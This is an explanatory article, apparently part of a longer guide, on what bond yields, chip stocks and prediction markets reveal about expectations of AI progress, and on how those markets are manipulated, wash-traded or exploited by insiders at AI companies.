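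Andrews and Farboodi then sorted the releases by whether they seemed to be good news about AI progress, using the Metaculus question on general AI that requires assembling a model Ferrari. The median date moved earlier for 17 releases and later for 13. Yields fell significantly only in the first group, but they didn't rise in the second. One possible reason is that the second group wasn't bad news. On another Metaculus question, about human-level AI by 2040, the probability rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around those releases, compared with 1.3 around the others.

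### What the falling yields might mean

In the simple model, a fall in yields after good news about AI is strange, because it would mean that each release lowered either expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the annual chance of extinction or unlimited plenty by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the reduction in expected growth would add up to about 1.5 points, more than all the growth in the 1% example above. Andrews and Farboodi consider these numbers surprisingly large and discuss several alternatives.

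| Explanation for lower yields | Effect of AI on growth | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| People expect consumption to grow more slowly | Lower | Yields fell most after signs of faster AI progress |
| Extinction or unlimited plenty seems less likely | Unclear | It would affect ordinary and inflation-linked bonds equally, but their relative prices changed |
| AI enriches shareholders, while people who rely on bonds and wages expect to lose | Can be higher | Share prices showed no clear reaction |
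| AI enriches wealthy people, who save most of their gains | Can be higher | Share prices showed no clear reaction |
| Growth improves the government's finances and makes its debt safer | Higher | The cost of insuring against a US default barely changed |

The last explanation comes from *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026). *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, by the bond manager PIMCO, combines it with extra saving by worried people and concludes that AI may lower real rates for some years even if it raises growth later. None of the difficulties in the table is decisive. For example, share prices are so volatile that a modest reaction could easily go unnoticed.

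Readers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same research. When the first version came out, Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered "No", presumably because yields had fallen instead of rising. The 2026 revision concludes that investors take the possibility seriously, because AI news moves bonds that have no direct connection to AI companies. The revision's conclusion is better supported if "taking it seriously" means only that investors react to the news, but its evidence can't show whether they expect a boom, a disaster or more inequality.

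A replication, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025), weakens the result further. It confirmed that yields fell around releases of closed models, but found that they rose by roughly 0.1 points around the median release of an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run. With both kinds included, the cumulative effect was hard to distinguish from zero. Investors may believe that open and closed models have different consequences, or the original pattern may partly reflect which releases the researchers counted.

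### Shares in chip and AI companies

Chow and colleagues give several reasons not to treat a rise in the share price of Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, as a sign that AGI is getting closer. Shares gain only if AI goes well, so a greater chance of AGI could lower their price if investors also feared extinction. Even if AI goes well, a government might take over the company that builds it, or the company might have promised to give up profits above some limit. The winning company might also be private, with shares the public can't buy.

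Higher interest rates also make future profits less valuable today. At a real rate of 2%, a profit of $100 in ten years is worth $82 now. If AI doubled the profit to $200 but raised the real rate to 10%, the $200 would be worth only $77 now. Land and raw materials have similar problems, though AI might make them very valuable because it can't replace them.

Suppose a company is worth $2 trillion and would be worth $1 trillion if AGI never arrived. If AGI would make it worth $21 trillion, its share price implies a 5% chance of AGI. If AGI would make it worth only $5 trillion, because competitors would take most of the profit, the same price implies a 25% chance. People who quote share prices as forecasts of AGI rarely state which value they assume.

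Shares are more useful for learning who investors think will gain. In the Iraq study, when the chance of war rose by ten percentage points, airline shares fell by about 4% and gold miners' shares rose by about 5%. A similar comparison for AI could show whether investors expect the profits to go to chipmakers, software companies or the businesses that use AI. However, Andrews and Farboodi found no clear movement in Nvidia's shares around model releases, even when they separated good news from bad.

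### Pairing AI contracts with asset prices

The AI equivalent of the Iraq study would compare the price of a contract on AGI with bond yields or share prices. Suppose that whenever Kalshi's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2030 rose by ten cents, the ten-year real yield rose by 0.05 percentage points. The Iraq study's reasoning would imply that the yield would be half a percentage point higher if the announcement were certain than if it were ruled out.

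This contract would be a worse measuring instrument than the one on Saddam because its price depends on what OpenAI chooses to announce and on what winnings would be worth after AGI. Random price movements would also shrink the estimated effect. If half the variation in the contract's price changes is noise, the estimate would be half the true size.

Andrews and Farboodi came closest to such a study with another test, which compared the size of each change in the Metaculus date with that of the change in yields. For ten-year inflation-linked bonds, the rank correlation was 0.61 over 15 trading days on each side of a release. Yields tended to fall most when the expected date of general AI moved earlier, the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' argument implies. Over 30 days on each side, the correlation was only 0.22, too weak to distinguish from zero.

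Even a strong and lasting correlation would have several possible explanations. Suppose the AGI contract rises by five cents on a day when real yields fall by 0.1 percentage points. The central bank may have hinted at lower interest rates, which would reduce yields directly and also make data centers cheaper to build. The two prices would then share a cause, as with confounders in conditional markets, and AGI might not lower yields. Or investors may have learned that AI will replace more workers than they thought, which would benefit owners and lead worried employees to save more. Yields would then fall because of a change in who benefits, even if total growth stayed the same.

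A change in when investors expect AGI can look like a change in the probability that it ever arrives. Suppose investors are certain that an AGI boom will begin at the start of 2031, and news moves that date to the start of 2029. The price of a contract that pays $1 if AGI arrives before 2030 rises from $0 to $1, although investors were already certain that AGI would arrive. A ten-year bond bought at the end of 2026 now covers two more years of the boom. If growth in those two years is 30% instead of 1%, the bond's yield would rise by 5.8 percentage points under the simple equation.

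Bonds of different lengths can help show when investors expect a change, much as questions about AGI with different deadlines do. If the five-year real rate is 2% and the ten-year rate is 3%, the implied rate for years six to ten is about 4%. A rise in that later rate alone would suggest that investors expect something to change after five years, but the change could be an economic boom, a growing risk of extinction or a government's need to borrow more.

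## Manipulation and insider trading

A price is a useful forecast if people trade on what they expect and have no control over what happens. Some traders deliberately break one of these conditions. This could happen with the earlier contract on whether an AI company will release its next model before 1 July, where Yes trades at 30 cents.

| Act | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading trades | A fan of the company buys Yes up to 45 cents so that journalists will call a release likely | The price is wrong, but the contract still settles correctly |
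| Changing the event | A manager who has bet on No delays the release until 2 July | The contract settles correctly on an event that the bet has altered |
| Corrupting the resolution | A bettor gets a limited test version ruled a release | The contract pays the wrong people |
| Faking volume | Someone with two accounts trades with themselves | The market looks busier than it is |

Insider trading is a different problem from manipulation, because an employee who knows a model's release date and bets on it usually makes the price more accurate.

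### Trades meant to mislead

Politicians have often bet on themselves to make themselves look likely to win. An AI company could similarly bet that its own model will rank first, and a lobbyist could bet against a safety bill to make it look doomed.

Early experiments suggested that attempts to manipulate prices fail. In *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market*, Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) gave traders partial information about an asset's value and paid some of them extra if its price was high. Those traders bid too much, but the others expected this and adjusted the prices at which they would trade, so prices were as accurate as they were without manipulators. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues (2008) asked outsiders to forecast asset values from prices alone. They found no evidence that manipulators who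 tried to mislead these outsiders made the forecasts worse. But in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, Deck, Lin and Porter (2013) found that well-funded manipulators with no other aim could destroy the accuracy of prices and mislead people who relied on them.

Laboratory markets are few and artificial, so Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tried manipulating real ones. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned 817 Manifold markets, many of them about AI, to three groups. They raised the price by five percentage points in the first group, lowered it by five points in the second, and left the third alone. The trades contained no information, so a perfect market would have fully reversed the price changes.

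| Time since the trade | Gap between the first two groups | Share undone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 points | 0% |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

More than half of the effect remained after two months, and each push had cost at most 200 mana, or about $2. In markets with an above-median number of traders, prices moved back by 33% of the push within a week, compared with 17% in the rest. The reversal was 47% in markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus and 23% in the others. That difference could be due to chance, or it may be because traders could check the price against a second forecast.

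Rasooly and Rozzi offer two reasons why the effect lasts. Cautious traders with limited money will not bet enough to restore the old price. In a simulation, 11 such traders undid only about 40% of a push, even though none of them had changed their mind. Real traders may also change their minds, because a sudden rise to 55% could mean that someone knows something they don't. If traders adopt the market price as their own belief, nobody corrects it.

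A follow-up study used 110 Manifold markets where people traded with a currency they could exchange for dollars. Trades that pushed the price by four points cost $15.72 on average, and their effect was again visible about a week later. Real money therefore didn't prevent manipulation, though prices in these markets may have recovered faster.

Earlier research had found much shorter effects. In a 1998 study by the economist Colin Camerer, the effect of large, random bets at racetracks vanished within about 20 minutes. But a race is over within the hour and regular bettors broadly agree on what the odds should be, neither of which is true of a market on AGI. Rasooly and Rozzi left out markets that would run past 2025 because they are less typical of other platforms, but they note that very long markets may be relatively easy to manipulate. Their results may therefore understate how long manipulation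 would affect prices in a market on AGI by 2040.

### When manipulators pay for accuracy

A manipulator who pushes a price away from its correct value lets other traders profit by correcting it. Suppose a contract is correctly priced at 50 cents in a market that uses Hanson's market maker with b at $100. Pushing the price to 60 cents costs about $22.30 for shares worth $20.27 on average. The manipulator expects to lose about $2, which the next trader can expect to gain by pushing the price back. If the manipulator pushed the price to 90 cents instead, that trader could expect to gain $51. If the manipulator pushes the price to 60 cents every day for 100 days and someone corrects it each time, the manipulator loses $204 on average.

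Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, built this idea into a model where traders choose how much to learn about the event. The manipulator wants the price near a target unknown to the other traders. They correct for the average push they expect, so that part doesn't affect the price. The unpredictable part, like the losses of noise traders, increases the reward for being well informed. More traders then do research, and prices can end up more accurate than without a manipulator.

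Traders will correct a manipulated price only if the profit is worth the effort, and $2 won't pay for a day's research into an obscure AI question. They have even less incentive on long questions, because their money is tied up until the payout. Someone could keep the price of a four-year AGI contract at 18 cents for months, and a trader who puts the chance at 5% but could earn 4% a year elsewhere would have no reason to sell.

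People who use prices may also respond badly to the mere possibility of manipulation. *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) describes an experiment in which managers used market prices to make decisions. When manipulators were present, the managers made too little use of the information in the prices. Suspecting manipulation also led them to choose worse policies, even when there was none. A government that suspects AI companies of betting on AI regulation might therefore ignore a good forecast.

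### The French trader and the simulated whale

In October 2024 Donald Trump's price on Polymarket rose above 60 cents while polls showed a close race. Much of the money came from one French trader with several accounts. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) puts the bet at $45 million and says it temporarily pushed up Trump's odds. Many people suspected that the trader was trying to make Trump look like the winner. Polymarket investigated and said it had found no evidence of manipulation and that the trader was betting on personal views. The trader told *The Wall Street Journal* that the aim was to make money, and described commissioning private polls that asked people how their neighbours would vote. The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis later estimated the trader's winnings at about $85 million.

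The private polls make an honest bet the more likely explanation. Trump's victory doesn't show that the higher price was right, because he could easily have won even if his true chance had been 50%. Someone looking only at the price couldn't have told whether a manipulator or a well-informed trader had moved it.

Smart and colleagues used a simulation to ask how much of a market's money such a "whale" needs. It had 100 ordinary traders, who received noisy but unbiased information about an election, and one whale with a fixed, mistaken view. If the whale holds a share ρ of all the money, the price settles at about

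(1 − ρ) × true value + ρ × whale's value

The market price is the average belief weighted by wealth, as in Wolfers and Zitzewitz's model. If the true value is 50 cents and a very wealthy trader, or whale, has 40% of the money and believes the value is 60 cents, the price rises to 54. In a simulation, the whale needed roughly that share to cause a meaningful error, which would make it about 67 times as rich as the average trader. Well-informed traders profited from the whale's mistake, but when traders copied the market price, the error faded more slowly and the price began to swing back and forth.

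A single trader could more easily hold a large share of the money in a small AI market than in betting on the 2024 election, where nobody had 40%. Polymarket's contracts on Anthropic's stock market valuation had attracted $319,365 of trading in total, including only $12,323 on the contract for a value below $1.25 trillion. Someone could become a whale there with a few thousand dollars. The simulated traders also kept receiving new information about the true value, which helped them correct the price, whereas traders in an AGI market may learn very little for years.

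Smart and colleagues suggest considering limits on trade sizes or budgets in election markets. Such limits would restrain very large traders, but also anyone trying to correct the price, as PredictIt's limits did.

### Moving the event itself

A trader who can affect an event has a reason to do so if

number of contracts × change in the chance of winning × $1 > cost of changing the event

Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts came close to a controlled test of this condition. Each paid $1 if Bitcoin's price was higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. The price at one instant decided the result, so a trader could buy the contract and then buy Bitcoin just before the close to push up the price. Dai and colleagues found that after the contracts launched in February 2026, the imbalance between buying and selling in the last ten seconds rose by about 50% on Binance, the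 largest cryptocurrency exchange. The increase was almost four times larger in windows where the result was still in doubt. Part of the resulting price movement reversed within ten seconds, which would be odd if traders had been reacting to real news.

The study labelled the 10% of windows with the most unusual late trading, about 1,600 of them, as manipulated. In those windows, 821 accounts made $8.2 million in two months, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million and market makers lost $0.6 million. The researchers identified the 821 accounts by their profits in those windows, so their gains there are expected. Their roughly break-even results in all the other windows are more informative.

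After the press reported the study, Polymarket changed the rule in August 2026, and the contracts now settle on the average price over the last 60 seconds. A ten-second push now moves the settlement price only a sixth as far. The same method identified 921 accounts that made $7.4 million in manipulated windows during the 79 days before the change. In an equally long period afterwards, they made $8,000. Accounts picked for past success usually make less afterwards, but their profits rarely fall by 99.9%. Longer contracts were also safer, with 15-minute ones raising the late imbalance by only about 7%.

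### Who could move an AI market

An AI company can decide the outcome of most contracts on its own products, because it chooses when to release a model and, for some contracts, whether to announce AGI. But delaying an important model by a week would probably cost a large company far more than it could win in today's AI markets. An engineer who holds 20,000 No contracts and can delay a release by a day, however, may gain thousands of dollars while the employer bears the cost. Small choices, such as whether to publish an announcement on Friday evening or Saturday morning, matter most just before a deadline.

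Companies can also affect a market's outcome through leaderboards. In April 2025 Meta entered Arena's rankings with a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it had tuned for conversation. That version came second, but the version Meta released to the public came 32nd when Arena tested it. Meta presumably wanted publicity rather than betting profits, but its entry would still have affected anyone who had bet on the ranking.

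Testing many versions in private also helps, even if they are all equally good. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private versions on Arena before that release. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of eight points. The highest score will be about 12 points too high on average. In November 2026 the leading company was only 16 points ahead of the next. More votes after release would shrink the error, but a monthly contract could settle first.

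The remedy for the Bitcoin contracts could work here too. A contract on the best model of the month could settle on the average ranking over the last two weeks instead of the ranking at noon on the last day, which would reduce the effect of a well-timed entry. Averaging would not stop a company from tuning its model to please voters throughout the period, and it can't be used for contracts on release dates.

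### Capturing the referee

On Polymarket, the people who rule on a disputed contract can also have money on it. In March 2025, Polymarket had a contract on whether Ukraine would agree to Donald Trump's minerals deal before April, and people had traded about $7 million on it. No deal existed, but the UMA token holders who ruled on the dispute voted Yes. Users traced about a quarter of the votes to one holder, who had cast some 5 million tokens through three accounts. Polymarket acknowledged that the ruling contradicted its guidance but refused refunds, saying this was not a market failure.

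UMA penalizes voters on the losing side, so someone with a quarter of the votes can lead others to vote for a false answer that they expect to win. The attack is profitable if the winnings exceed the penalties plus any fall in the value of the attacker's tokens. In August 2025 UMA began letting only a list of experienced users propose results. That should reduce careless or dishonest proposals, but token holders still have the final vote.

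Kalshi's staff have no coins to vote with, and the exchange can discipline them, but every exchange depends on outside sources to settle contracts. In November 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, whose maps settled Polymarket contracts on the war in Ukraine, said someone had made an unauthorized edit to its map. The edit appeared just as a contract on the town of Myrnohrad was settling. The institute didn't link the edit to betting.

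AI contracts are vulnerable in similar ways. A single employee at a leaderboard could change a score or delay an update. A contract on whether experts regard a system as AGI would be easier to manipulate than one on a published number, because voters could defend either answer.

### Fake trading

In wash trading, one person or a group acting together takes both sides of a trade. *High-Frequency Market Manipulation Detection with a Markov-modulated Hawkes process* (2025) quotes the European regulators' definition, which covers trades that don't change who bears the risk, or that move it only between people acting together. Exchanges can stop an account from trading with itself, but linked accounts are harder to catch. Exchanges may also benefit from wash trading, because their rankings depend heavily on reported volume.

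Polymarket was an easy place to wash trade for years, because it charged no fees on most trades and anyone could open more accounts. Many users also expected it to issue a token and reward active traders with it. In *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2025) looked for groups of accounts that traded mostly with each other and rarely held a position for long. They estimated that about a quarter of Polymarket's volume over roughly three years was fake. The share approached 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and rose again to about 20% by October 2025. During the 2024 election, the research firm Chaos Labs estimated that a third of the volume in Polymarket's presidential market was wash trading.

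These estimates are based on patterns of behaviour that some legitimate trading software may also show. On Kalshi, where fees average a little over a cent per contract, faking a million contracts would cost at least $12,000.

Fake volume has little effect on the price, because the trader buys and sells the same amount, but it misleads people who use volume to judge whether a price is reliable. Rasooly and Rozzi found that busy markets were somewhat harder to manipulate. However, ten thousand trades between two accounts don't bring in anyone who would correct a wrong price. For a small AI market, the number of independent traders and the cost of moving the price by five points are better guides to reliability than total volume.

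### Bets from inside AI companies

In February 2026 *Wired* reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using the company's confidential information on prediction markets. Fidji Simo, the head of OpenAI's applications business, had told staff about the firing in an internal message, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes the report. OpenAI did not identify the employee or the trades.

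The financial data firm Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 Polymarket accounts as suspected insider bets on OpenAI since March 2023. The bets were on the release dates of products such as GPT-5 and the video generator Sora, and on whether Sam Altman would keep his job. The firm considered the age of each account, its trading history and the size of the bet.

The strongest example of suspected insider trading comes from the launch of OpenAI's web browser. In the 40 hours before it, 13 wallets that had never traded before bet $309,486 on the right outcome. One person may have owned several of them, or a rumour could have reached several people at once. Two days after Altman's dismissal, a new wallet bet on his return and made over $16,000. This case is weaker because the press was already reporting talks about bringing him back, so a newspaper reader could have made the same bet.

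The Information described another cluster. In the week before OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that the company would release a new language model by 13 December. Four of them made over $13,000 between them. This isn't conclusive evidence of insider trading either, because the press had reported a few days earlier that the model was coming soon.

The amounts are small for people with AI salaries, but the opportunities grow as the markets do. ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) reports that in May 2026 US prosecutors charged a Google security engineer with making more than $1 million on Polymarket by using inside information about what people were searching for on Google. The engineer did not enter a plea at the first court appearance.

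### The statement on extinction

Insiders moved an AI market in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety was preparing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. On 20 May, ten days before publication, a Manifold user who knew of the plan opened markets on whether another well-known statement on AI risk would appear by the end of May, June or July.

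Traders with no inside information soon pushed the May market down from 50% to 10%. A few people in AI research then began buying Yes, at first with bets of about $3. On 23 May at least one person who had seen the letter, the list of signatories and the date told two others, and all three bet heavily. The center asked the market's creator to delete it. The creator sold their own Yes shares, hid some comments and removed the market from public listings, which made other users more curious.

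Several insiders agreed not to buy above 55%, where every 55 mana they spent would return 100, rather than push the price to 95%. They also filled the comments with jokes, so that others would think people were buying Yes for fun. The price stayed near 50% for days while several people knew the answer. One of the site's best forecasters was 95% sure that some bettors had inside information but thought they were unsure of the date. He bet No on May and Yes on June and July, and lost a sizeable amount on May.

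The market was a useful warning, since 50% was much closer to the truth than 10%, but the insiders had a financial reason not to reveal the rest of what they knew. The center's director said that a leak could have come before the organization had a press release ready and weakened the statement's effect. A more careful signatory waited for the statement to appear on the center's website, then bought the market up from 59% to 92%, 24 minutes before the center announced the statement on Twitter.

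### Should insiders be allowed to trade?

Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, used to defend informed bets as a benefit of the market. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* quotes him as saying that Polymarket "creates this financial incentive to divulge information". If a market is meant to forecast, excluding the people who know most seems perverse. In decision markets, trades by officials would even remove some of the bias that their private knowledge creates.

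A standard model of trading by Glosten and Milgrom (1985) shows both the benefit and the harm of insider trading. Suppose a release by Friday has a 50% chance, and a share α of traders are insiders who know whether it will happen. The rest buy or sell at random. A market maker can't tell them apart, so to break even it must sell Yes at (1 + α)/2 and buy it at (1 − α)/2, a gap of α.

| Insiders' share of traders | Price to buy Yes | Price to sell Yes | Forecast after five more buyers than sellers |
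|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 cents | 50 cents | 50% |
| 5% | 52.5 cents | 47.5 cents | 62% |
| 20% | 60 cents | 40 cents | 88% |

With more insiders, prices reflect their information sooner, but ordinary traders pay more. When 20% of traders are insiders, someone who buys for fun loses 10 cents per contract on average. If enough of these ordinary traders leave, the insiders have nobody to profit from, and the market maker may stop offering prices too. This is the no-trade problem again, and AI markets already have few ordinary traders.

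Insider bets can also reveal information that is more valuable when kept secret. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) examined 78,496 long-shot bets on Polymarket and identified 152 suspicious wallets in markets on military events. It warns that if speculators can spot insider bets and copy them in real time, foreign armies can too. An AI company's rivals could learn about an unreleased model in the same way. The public gains little from seeing the probability of a release a few days early, but a price that reveals an unannounced security failure could help attackers before anyone has fixed it.

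The most serious objection is that insiders can acquire a stake in the outcome. A safety tester with 20,000 Yes contracts on a release by Friday would receive $20,000 if the model passed in time and nothing if it failed. Even if the tester judged the model honestly, others would doubt the result. The bet might improve the forecast of the release date, but a safety test people can trust is much more important.

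If a company hides evidence that its model is dangerous, protected reporting to a regulator is a better way for an insider to reveal it than placing a bet. A bet might alert the public, but it doesn't explain what is wrong, and others may mistake it for a guess. It also rewards the insider for staying quiet until they have finished buying.

### The rules in late 2026

US law restricts insider trading in event contracts less than in shares. The main provision is CFTC Rule 180.1, which bans fraud and deception. Levin, Deegan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* that the rule doesn't generally forbid people to trade on information that others lack. The trade becomes unlawful if the trader deceptively obtained or used confidential information in breach of a duty to its source. An employee who bets on a secret release date would probably break the rule, but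 someone who infers the date from job advertisements would not.

By the same reasoning, a company might be able to bet on its own plans without betraying anyone's confidence. But Levin and colleagues treat influence over an event as a separate risk, and a trader who uses that influence to win a bet could face a manipulation case. Dai and colleagues point out that federal law also requires exchanges to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". A contract that depends entirely on whether one company announces AGI seems hard to reconcile with that standard.

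Criminal cases have begun to test the law. ABC News reports that prosecutors charged Gannon Van Dyke, a US special forces soldier, over Polymarket bets on the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro. Van Dyke pleaded not guilty in April 2026. In February, Israel indicted two people accused of betting on privileged military information.

Exchanges can prohibit more than the law does, and some do, according to Levin and colleagues. Kalshi bans insider trading. It opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and exceeded that number in the first three months of 2026. Its staff compare customers' names with lists of campaign employees, among other checks. It has penalized a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast, a former candidate for governor of California, and three congressional candidates who bet on their own races. Similar checks for AI would require lists of each company's employees and the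 contractors with early access to its models, and no public register contains them.

AI companies can set stricter rules for their own staff. OpenAI prohibits employees from using confidential information for personal gain, including on prediction markets. The Information reported in December 2025 that more companies were extending their share-trading rules to cover prediction markets. A sensible rule would also cover play-money markets, since people bet on the extinction statement even though they could win only mana and a little money for charity.

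*Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading* (Stephanie, 2026) reports that Tarek Mansour, Kalshi's chief executive, argued in October 2026 that transparent trading helps expose insiders. Records do help after the fact, as the OpenAI wallets show, but Polymarket's public ledger doesn't name the wallets' owners. *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that from 29 January 2027 exchanges must collect data on traders' identities, and that the CFTC will bring event contracts under the reporting system it uses for futures. This should make it easier to link suspicious bets on US exchanges to a trader's employer, but it may do little about anonymous wallets offshore.
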